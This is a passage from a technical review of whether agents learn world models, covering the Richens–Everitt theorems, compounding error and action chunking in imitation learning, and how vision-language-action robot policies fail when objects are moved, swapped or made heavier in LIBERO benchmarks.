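To test whether a clear sky causes frost, the experimenter repeats the procedure with the sky fixed as clear, then as cloudy. If the chance of frost differs, the sky affects it. The experimenter can then test the causes of the cloud in the same way, working backwards through the diagram. A grower who always chooses well must respond correctly to each of these announcements, so the experimenter can recover the whole causal model from the grower's choices alone.

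The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed response would always be enough. It also excludes rare environments in which the probabilities cancel out, and assumes that whoever reconstructs the model knows the payoff function. Most importantly for multi-step behaviour, the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Covering seedlings meets this condition because it does not change the weather, whereas closing a gripper violates it by changing where the mug is. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without this restriction, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version for agents that do affect their environment, such as a robot handling tools in a factory.

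Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model contains enough information to find a low-regret policy after any such intervention. Having such a model does not guarantee that an agent will compute that policy.

Their theorem also limits what training data can achieve. Observations alone often fit more than one causal diagram. If a learner has only records of clear skies and frosts occurring together, it cannot tell which causes which, however many such records it has. No training method can then guarantee low regret after someone intervenes on the sky or the frost. The learner needs data from interventions or further assumptions about how the environment works.

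### Varied goals and transition models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. The model they recover is T, the transition function in the formula for a planner. T gives the probability P that an action in one state leads to a particular next state.

A goal in their framework is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one, so the agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the maximum. For any such agent, an algorithm can recover an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

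|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Greater depth reduces the error, and a higher failure rate increases it. Some examples make the sizes clearer:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 10% | 14 points |
| 90% | 101 | 10% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 101 | 90% | 13 points |
| 1% | 101 | 10% | 1.5 points |

An agent that achieves long goals at one tenth of the best possible rate usually fails, but it must still have a fairly accurate model. In the last row, however, the permitted error is larger than the probability being estimated. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent need not have learned about rare transitions. A robot could therefore satisfy the bound without knowing that one grasp in a hundred tips the mug over, which is the sort of event that tests a habit chain.

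The algorithm offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot must grasp a mug ten times in the same way, putting it back after each attempt. It can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one bet. If the grasp works 90% of the time, the chance of at most 8 successes is about 26%, and the chance of at most 9 is about 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches from the second bet to the first when r reaches 9. An observer who sees that switch can infer that the grasp succeeds between about 84% and 93% of the time. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

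The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimises only the result of its next action. To put a mug in the hand at once, such an agent needs to know which grasp is most likely to work, but not whether the two best grasps work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. It never has to weigh up a run of outcomes, so the betting method cannot recover these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the policies of some such agents reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, by constructing an agent that is optimal whatever those probabilities are.

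They tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm still recovered the transitions with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents could handle deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough to recover the transitions in practice, at least in environments this small.

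The original proof assumed that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that act at random, its proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices provide no information about the grasp.

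The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates this assumption because it has irreversible pushes, as does a kitchen where mugs can break. The taxi models fall outside the theorem for a different reason. They accept only a single destination, which is a goal of depth one, and the bound gives no information at n = 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with a model that has no map but reaches its destination every time under normal conditions.

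### What the theorems leave open

The 2024 theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least one of the interventions it covers, but it does not identify which one. The agent might fail as soon as a grasp misses, or only under a combination of changes that never occurs in practice. A habit chain that retries missed grasps can handle that disturbance without a general model, because under the theorem only agents that withstand the whole set of interventions need a full one.

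The 2025 theorem bears less directly on distribution shift because it concerns new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. An accurate model of the T-Maze without ice would not predict what happens on the ice. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because an agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

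Because general agents do not perform equally well on every task, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition, based on goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. Separate guarantees fit the cases of brittleness better. A robot that does well on goals involving successful grasps would have to model those grasps, but this would not show whether it also models misses.

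Another objection is that the term "world model" is misleading. In the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a reader of the 2024 paper argues that a world model should be an internal component that the agent consults when deciding what to do, whereas the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. The post compares this with the theorem that a consistent gambler behaves as if maximising a utility function, which does not show that the gambler has one in mind.

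Richens and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 paper. They say their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), a title that is easier to misread. They reject part of the comparison with gamblers. They argue that theorems of that kind can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and that those beliefs may have nothing to do with reality, whereas their algorithm recovers the true transition probabilities.

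A hypothetical agent with a table of the best action for every possible history and goal would pass all the tests in the proof. The algorithm would extract an accurate model from it, although the agent never predicted anything. In the terms used here, it would be following stored responses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that any policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that sense, having a world model does not distinguish a planner from a sufficiently large collection of habits. No real agent could store such a table for a complex environment, so planning is a plausible alternative, but this argument depends on memory limits and is not part of the theorems.

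The post's other complaint is that Richens and Everitt tell the agent which intervention has taken place, while real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt already reply in their paper that an agent that can cope without being told can also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires whatever knowledge the easier one does. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it leaves the theorem without an account of how agents notice a change. A robot might know exactly what to do after a missed grasp and still carry an empty hand to the shelf because it failed to detect the miss.

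The random-walk taxi model has a related weakness, since it has a good map but loses track of its position. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know more about its environment than its behaviour reveals, for instance because it plans badly, and that probes of its internal activity may then find a world model that their algorithm misses. Editing that activity, as researchers did with the taxi model and the Sokoban network, can show whether the world model affects what the agent does. But Richens and colleagues warn against treating such edits as proof that a world model exists, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed internal state comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

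## Imitation learning: how errors compound and what action chunks change

The taxi model that usually failed after a single forced turn had learned by imitating correct routes. Many robots learn the same way. In behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.

The recordings contain only the states that the demonstrator reached. A skilled person rarely tips the mug over, so few recordings show a tipped mug. The policy copies imperfectly, so a mistake can lead it to a state that the demonstrator never reached. It has no example to copy there, which makes another mistake more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error. A cloned policy's experience is narrow from the start because it comes from the demonstrator, whereas Suau and colleagues' maze agents narrowed their own.

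### How one mistake can cost a whole task

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly errors can compound. A task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε(t) be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator at step t, in the states that the demonstrator visits. Let ε be the average of ε(t) over the T steps.

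Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the demonstrator, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε(t). After that, the training error says nothing about how the learner will behave. In the worst case it pays the full cost on that step and on all the steps that remain, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε(t) · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε(t) = T · Tε = T²ε

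For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1.

A learner can reach the bound. If it always gets the first step wrong and would get the other 99 right, its average error rate is 0.01, but it may still fail on all 100 steps. Evenly spread mistakes are less damaging. With an independent 1% chance of a mistake at every step, the learner makes at least one mistake in 63% of attempts. If it never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average.

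### Corrections in the learner's own states

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. For each state the learner reached, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to its data and trains again, and the cycle repeats. If the learner tends to knock the mug over, the data will soon include tipped mugs and what to do about them.

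The extra cost then grows in proportion to T, provided that mistakes are recoverable. Suppose a single wrong action, after which the demonstrator takes over, adds at most u to the total cost. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. With u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 3. If one wrong action can make the task impossible to complete, as a bad push can in Sokoban, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The guarantee also requires enough rounds of correction and a policy flexible enough to fit all the pooled data.

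Labelling hundreds of states out of context is hard for a person. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot, takes over when something goes wrong, and demonstrates the rest of the task.

### When copying is enough, and when it is not

Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, holds the error rate per step, ε, fixed as the task length, T, grows. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra instead fixed the number of demonstrations, n. Each demonstration supplies T actions to learn from, so ε can fall roughly as 1/(nT). The bound then becomes T/n, which is linear in T.

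Under certain assumptions, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the demonstrator provably does not depend on the number of steps, T. The learner must train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action. One of the policies it can represent must match the demonstrator, and the same policy must apply at every step, so that there isn't more to learn in a longer task. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range R, as it does when the robot earns a single point for finishing. For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall is then at most about R · log|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among and n is the number of demonstrations. If rewards accumulate at every step, R grows with T, and so does this bound.

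This reasoning depends on the learner often choosing exactly the right action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is ill-suited to continuous control. A policy can press the same button as the demonstrator, but it will almost never choose exactly the same joint angle. Almost every action is then slightly wrong, and the policy's performance depends on whether these small errors grow.

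Errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in such systems, when the demonstrator and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic, the imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger, as a function of T, than its error on the demonstrations. This is a worst-case result. For any method that learns such an imitator from demonstrations alone, there is at least one system of this kind where the error grows exponentially. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% a step reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

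Simchowitz and colleagues also list the ways to avoid exponential error growth. The imitator can be non-smooth, use more than the current state, or act with randomness that varies strongly from state to state. Alternatively, the demonstrations can be sufficiently spread out. A second result, which Zhang and colleagues restate, is that if a system is stable only while the demonstrator is in control, no learning method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case without different data.

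A one-dimensional example shows how a harmless system can become unstable. Let x be a robot hand's distance from the demonstrated path and u the correction it makes, with the distance at the next step given by

x′ = 0.5x + u

Without any correction u, the distance x from the path halves at every step. A perfect demonstrator never leaves the path, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0, and every rule of the form u = kx fits them perfectly. If the learner ends up with k = 0.7, its training error is zero, but off the path x′ = 0.5x + 0.7x = 1.2x, so after 40 steps any deviation is about 1,470 times as large.

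### Why looking less often can help

Most modern imitation learners predict an action chunk, a short block of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of it before the policy receives a new observation. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made the practice popular, and some policies now run for half a second to a second between observations. This open-loop execution often improves results, although control engineers usually advise against it.

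Zhang and colleagues explain it by the stability of the system the robot acts on. A system is open-loop stable, in their sense, if two runs with slightly different starting points and actions stay close together:

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C · ρ^(t−1) · ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C · Σ ρ^(t−1−k) · ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

Here x and x′ are the states in the two runs, u and u′ are the actions, the sum covers the earlier steps k, and C is a constant. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the effect of any difference fades with time. In the example above, C is 1 and ρ is 0.5.

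If the robot executes long enough chunks in such a system, their theorem guarantees that the error over the whole task is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, and it increases as ρ gets closer to 1. The guarantee doesn't apply if the robot predicts a long chunk but looks again after the first action.

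The theorem also makes an assumption about the chunk itself. It must consist of the actions that the learned policy would take in some simulated system that the policy keeps stable. The simulation may be wrong about the real system. Suppose, in the example, that the learner's simulation has the distance halving at every step under its own corrections. From a starting distance x₀, it plans corrections of 0.7x₀, 0.35x₀, 0.175x₀ and so on. The actual distance after a chunk of ℓ steps is then

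x(ℓ) = 0.5^ℓ · (1 + 1.4ℓ) · x₀

| Steps between observations | Distance after one chunk | Distance after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 x₀ | 1,470 x₀ |
| 2 | 0.95 x₀ | 0.36 x₀ |
| 4 | 0.41 x₀ | 0.0001 x₀ |
| 8 | 0.05 x₀ | 0.0000002 x₀ |

The learner's reaction to a deviation is wrong in every row. A learner that observes at every step reacts wrongly to the result of its last wrong reaction. With longer chunks, the system has time to recover from the mistake before the learner reacts again.

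A robot arm can come close to this condition if its policy outputs target positions for the hand. A fast low-level controller then pulls the hand towards each target and counteracts small disturbances. A legged robot without such a controller may fall over if its motion isn't corrected.

### Noise in the demonstrations

Suppose the distance in the example grows by itself, with x′ = 1.1x + u, and the demonstrator counteracts this with u = −0.6x. Observing less often no longer helps, because the system amplifies errors between observations. The learner needs the demonstrator's correction, which recordings that stay on the path don't contain.

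Zhang and colleagues' solution is to add random noise to the demonstrator's commands in some demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot off the path, so the demonstrator has to bring it back. The recording keeps the demonstrator's intended action, without the noise. A single noisy run would show the learner that a deviation of 1 calls for a correction of −0.6.

The error then provably grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the system is stable with the demonstrator in control, the system and the policies are smooth, and the noise is not too large. Half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, because a learner that trains only on noisy runs becomes less accurate on the normal path. The same noise level works in every direction, since noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most data about those directions. Unlike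 DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection. It covers only small deviations near the path, so it would not teach a robot what to do about a mug on its side.

The experiments supported both parts of the theory. The chunking experiment used Tool Hang, a task from the simulated benchmark robomimic that requires precise insertion. A trained, deterministic network provided 100 demonstrations, and the learners observed the full state, so chunks had no hidden information to compensate for. Executing slightly longer chunks still greatly improved success, while the length of the predicted chunk had only a small effect.

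In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a position controller, chunking performed very badly. Noisy demonstrations improved performance there about as much as DAgger did. But the learner failed badly when the noise was strong and the noisy actions were recorded as the ones the demonstrator intended. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simply adding noise, because its early policies were so poor that the states they reached were of little use.

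### Old observations instead of fewer observations

If chunks help because the robot observes less often, a policy that uses an observation at every step should lose the benefit. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They trained policies on human demonstrations from robomimic and from Libero, another simulated benchmark. These were the success rates, using the best chunk length or delay for each set of tasks:

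| Tasks | Latest observation, every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero, an old observation was about as good as a chunk. Lazzati and colleagues' explanation is that an earlier observation contains less of the robot's own accumulated error, so it looks more like the training data. Their theory does not require the system to absorb disturbances. It assumes only that the deviation at the next step is at most the present deviation plus the error in the action. A policy that reacts at every step can then double its deviation each time, by adding a wrong reaction as large as the deviation itself. With a chunk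 or a delay of k steps, it can add k such reactions before it responds to their effects. The total error can therefore grow by these factors:

2^T for a policy that reacts at every step

(k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks or delays of k steps

For T = 100, the first factor is about 10³⁰. The second is about 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. None of these numbers is a realistic forecast, but in the theory, a delay protects a policy as much as chunking does. A delay also stabilizes the example with k = 0.7. If the learner bases each correction on the previous observation and applies the second action of its planned chunk, the deviation shrinks by about 11% a step in the long run.

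Chunking also helps because of the way people demonstrate. In one Libero task, the demonstrator moves the gripper to a drawer handle, pauses for several steps, and then pulls. Nothing in the scene changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long the pause has lasted. At each step, it either waits or pulls, each with some probability. A chunk or a delay can reproduce the whole pause. But across the 90 tasks, the amount of such behaviour had little correlation with how much chunking helped, so it is not the only cause.

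Fixed delays performed worse than chunks on robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to an effect like that of an ensemble, in which several models' combined predictions are better than a typical member's. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations. Choosing the delay at random at every step closed most of the gap. Random delays also matched or exceeded chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials of each policy per task. At control rates of 50 to 60 actions a second, however, single delayed actions could not replace chunks.

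### What a policy can remember

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put more weight on pauses and other behaviour that depends on the past. They trained policies to assemble part of a simulated table while seeing only the last two camera frames, and varied how many actions the robot carried out between observations. Success peaked at an intermediate number of actions with human demonstrations, but was highest with observation at every step when the demonstrator was a script that responded only to what the policy could also see. The intermediate peak returned when they added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted demonstrations.

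The failures looked like a habit chain with an ambiguous cue. The robot hovered over the table leg and kept realigning its gripper until time ran out. In the demonstrations, the same view sometimes came before another alignment and sometimes before the grasp, and two frames did not contain enough information to determine which should come next.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, fixed many missed insertions but not the endless alignment, because the corrections contained the same ambiguity. The corrections also barely changed the best number of actions between observations. More memory lowered that number. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included pauses, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and took fewer than four actions between observations succeeded up to 93.2% of the time. The best two-frame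 policy took six actions between observations and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, where chunks helped even though the demonstrator had nothing to remember. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment used too little data. They also suspect that its demonstrator, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, became harder to imitate once the researchers had filtered out its failures. Their own results support the first explanation. The robot did best with four actions between observations when it had only 100 scripted demonstrations, but the advantage of waiting to observe disappeared with 200 or more. Lazzati and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task on Libero, where compounding error probably matters more. They also found that policies with a long memory usually perform very poorly, which may again reflect the amount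 of data.

### Do small errors actually fade?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the system absorbs errors at the same rate ρ everywhere. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmarks. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and its results need independent confirmation.

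At each state, Goyal added a small random error to one movement of the hand, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error. In the open-loop test, the robot then replayed the remaining actions without any correction. In the closed-loop test, the policy chose a new action at every step. Goyal tracked the distance d(j) between the disturbed and undisturbed runs after j steps, and fitted

log d(j) ≈ α + λj

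where α reflects the size of the initial disturbance. A positive λ means that the error grows, and a negative one means that it fades. A state counted as growing or fading only if the fitted rate amounted to at least a doubling or halving over the measured period, and if its direction was statistically clear. The results at demonstration states were typical of the open-loop test:

| Task | Faded over 24 steps | Grew over 24 steps | Faded over 8 steps | Grew over 8 steps |
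|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee machine | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Open a drawer | 2.5% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 77.3% |

The remaining states met neither standard. Errors clearly faded in very few states, whichever period Goyal used. The share of states with growing errors depended heavily on the period, because the two runs usually separated during the first few steps and then stayed about the same distance apart. Growth was also modest. At the median rate for Tool Hang, an error would grow by a factor of about 1.9 over 24 steps, far less than in the worst-case theorems.

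Replanning was no more reliable at removing errors. In the closed-loop test, errors clearly faded in only 3 to 88 states per task and did not in hundreds of others. There were hardly any states where errors grew under replay but faded under replanning. Replanning often prevented clear growth, but it seldom brought the robot back to its original course. Behaviour cloning had given these policies few examples of how to return.

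The measurements cast doubt on whether common benchmarks meet the condition of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, that the system absorbs errors, but they do not refute the theorem itself. The benchmarks may fail this condition because many robot policies command movements relative to the hand's current position. A single wrong command then leaves the hand displaced, and replaying the other commands preserves the displacement. This would produce the early rise and the plateau.

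Tool Hang also fits poorly with the stability explanation. Of the three robomimic tasks that appear in both studies, it had the fastest error growth in Goyal's measurements and by far the largest gain from chunking in Lazzati and colleagues' results. If chunks worked mainly because the system absorbs errors, the task with the fastest error growth would more likely gain the least. Three tasks are too few to settle this, and Goyal did not test whether the measured growth rates predict success or the best chunk length.

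### When a fixed sequence is more robust

A fixed sequence is more robust than a reactive policy when the policy's reactions would do more harm than the errors they respond to, even if those errors persist. For example, a hand that stays two millimetres off course may still put the mug on the shelf, but it may fail if the policy overcorrects at every step. Harmful reactions are most likely when the policy was trained on few demonstrations and little recovery from mistakes, and when its input includes too little of the recent past to determine which movement it has already begun.

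Better data and memory can reverse the advantage of long action chunks, especially if the next action depends on something that happens partway through a chunk. Zeng and colleagues trained a real two-armed robot to tip a single pill out of a bottle, stopping as soon as one fell. With two frames of memory, the robot did best with eight actions between observations, among the settings they tried. With eight frames, it did best with two actions, and its success rate was higher. They found the same pattern when the robot slid a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. Each setting had only 20 trials per task.

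The length of a chunk also limits how long a robot can continue after a failed step without a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues' arm carried out 15 actions a second in chunks of ten, so it got a new observation every two thirds of a second. An arm that closes its fingers on air early in such a chunk may start towards the shelf, but it will soon get an image of its empty hand. Whether it then goes back for the mug depends on what it learned in training to do with an empty hand in that position.

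## Robot policies when objects are moved or removed

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and outputs movements, usually in action chunks. Developers typically start from a large network that can already relate images to text, train it on recordings from many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are among the most widely tested. A VLA is trained on far more varied data than a maze agent or a taxi model, so it ought to cope better when someone moves an object.

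The usual test is LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Lazzati and colleagues also used. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and developers normally report the success rate on 40 of the tasks. π0.5 reaches 96.9%. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test scenes nearly repeat the training scenes. The instruction, objects, background and goal are the same, and the starting positions differ too little to notice by eye. A policy that had memorised one movement per task could therefore score very well.

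### Reaching for an object that is gone

To check for memorisation, Zhou and colleagues altered a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on empty space. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. The policy also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

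Delivering the soup is goal misgeneralisation, like shelving the sugar bowl, while grasping at nothing is a competence failure. Both errors make sense if the policy reaches in response to the scene as a whole. The bottle was always present in the demonstrations, so a policy could learn to reach without checking for it and perform no worse in training.

These were individual examples, without success rates. Zhou and colleagues tested the models more systematically by moving the target object increasing distances. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5's did at roughly 0.4. The paper did not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres, so the limits are about 14 and 28 centimetres.

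π0.5 evidently adjusts its reach to what the cameras show, but this works only near the positions it saw in training. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the policies recall stored movements and do not locate the object is therefore too strong for π0.5. When Singh and Kanjilal ran its public version on the same files, it succeeded in at least 91% of episodes with the object moved 7 centimetres and about 60% at 14 centimetres. A fixed movement could hardly pick up an object 14 centimetres from its usual place. The policy's behaviour is closer to a habit chain whose cues generalise a little than to an open-loop sequence.

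Another test in LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, so another object may be where the target used to be. π0.5 succeeded in about 21% of these episodes on average, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks. When instructed to do both in sequence, the policy consistently failed and produced fragments of familiar movements. One possible reason is that the demonstrations of the first task ended with the bowl on the stove, so the policy had no example of reaching for the knob from there. The researchers illustrate this failure with a single pair of tasks, so it is weak evidence about how often VLAs can combine what they have learned.

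### Changed views and changed movements

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models with seven kinds of change: camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. Changes to the camera position and starting pose caused the largest drops. For example, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera view and to 6.6% with a different starting pose.

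The researchers then separated the layout changes into two kinds. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to five of the policies, but moving the target made those five much less successful. They could evidently ignore clutter, so the unfamiliarity of the scene alone does not explain their failures with moved targets.

Another experiment blocked the main camera's view and left only a camera on the robot's wrist. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. A close-up view may therefore be enough to guide much of a grasp, although it helps only if the hand gets near the object.

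Later figures look much better. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The policy's success rate was lowest with changed camera views (72.0%) and changed starting poses (76.6%). It was 86.0% with changed layouts and more than 95% with changed lighting or backgrounds.

The same policy can score about 85% on LIBERO-Plus and 21% on LIBERO-PRO when objects swap places, because the benchmarks change different things. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* that LIBERO-Plus mainly alters what the policy observes. If only the lighting changes, for example, the movement from the demonstrations still puts a bottle in a basket. LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests require a different movement.

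The two benchmarks agree fairly well on similar changes. LIBERO-PRO also includes tests with restyled objects and reworded instructions, and π0.5 scores about 96% on both. The overall average depends heavily on the mix of tests. For example, OpenVLA averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO even though it solves none of the position or task tests.

### The instruction that may not have reached the robot

LIBERO-PRO's task tests keep a familiar scene but change the goal. On the public leaderboard, π0.5 averages 1% success on them. A detail of the software makes this figure hard to interpret, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that π0.5 ignores the instruction and does whatever it was trained to do in that scene.

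The benchmark stores the new goal and the new instruction inside a task file but leaves the file name unchanged. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the usual evaluation software takes the instruction from the file name. The robot therefore receives the old instruction while the software checks for the new goal, so a robot that does exactly what it was told is scored as a failure.

In an independent evaluation, π0.5 scored an average of 26% with the new instruction and 4% with the instruction from the file name. The 26% figure comes from a discussion thread among the benchmark's users, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the measurement. They also could not determine which instruction the leaderboard policies had received.

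The averages combine four groups of tasks with very different results. With the new instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of episodes in the group that tests spatial relations, but only 10% in the group where the robot puts items in a basket. The model therefore follows some new instructions, though much less reliably than familiar ones.

LIBERO-Plus provides separate evidence that instructions can have little influence on policies. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, performed about as well on the basket tasks with a blank instruction as with the correct one. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested object and the goal, its success rate fell nearly to zero. In the episodes they inspected, policies often went for the original object. The scene was enough to identify the task in training, so the instruction was redundant, like the colour signal in the T-Maze.

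### Heavier objects and borrowed skills

Moving an object changes where the robot's hand must go. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (October 2026), Xu instead left objects in place and made them heavier. Xu tested six VLAs on 23 LIBERO tasks, with 20 episodes per task in each condition.

Thirteen tasks used closed containers, whose contents the robot could not see. The instruction named a "full carton of milk", for example, and the carton's simulated mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In the other ten tasks, the instruction stayed the same, but coffee or soup appeared in an open mug or bowl, and the mass rose to match.

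People lift heavier objects more slowly, so Xu compared the first ten movement commands after each grasp. Let d be the average difference between the commands in two episodes. The ratio is

R = d(original, changed) / average of d(original, original) and d(changed, changed)

R was close to 1 for most policies and conditions, which means the change affected the commands no more than repeating the same task did. These policies lifted a full carton in the same way as an ordinary one.

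Three policies changed how they lifted objects in response to the instruction's wording or the visible contents, not mass. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, with a ratio of 1.38 for vertical movement, but also when it mentioned an empty carton or simply a "carton of milk", at the original mass. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted mugs and bowls with visible contents faster, the opposite of what people do.

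Increased mass caused only part of the drop in success rates in the heavier conditions. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction described a full container and the mass increased, but rewording the instruction without changing the mass lowered success nearly as much. Across all six policies, success with the full container was at most 8 percentage points lower than with one described as empty. With visible contents, π0.5 fell from 90% to 77%, but no condition combined the same contents with the original mass, so the unfamiliar appearance may explain some of that loss.

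These results fit the idea that VLAs replay learned movements, but they provide little evidence about whether a policy would correct a lift that was going badly. Three of the policies commit to 50 actions at a time, and for these Xu used only commands that the policy had chosen before it could observe how the object responded to lifting. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy anticipates a heavy object from words or pictures. The demonstrations also gave the policies no reason to anticipate weight, because LIBERO assigns every object the same density.

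A test on a real robot arm found a similar tendency to repeat practised movements. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained π0.5 on one skill with each of two objects, using 16 demonstrations per skill-object pair. In one scenario, it learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres. When then told to rotate the banana, it usually selected the banana but moved it back instead of rotating it.

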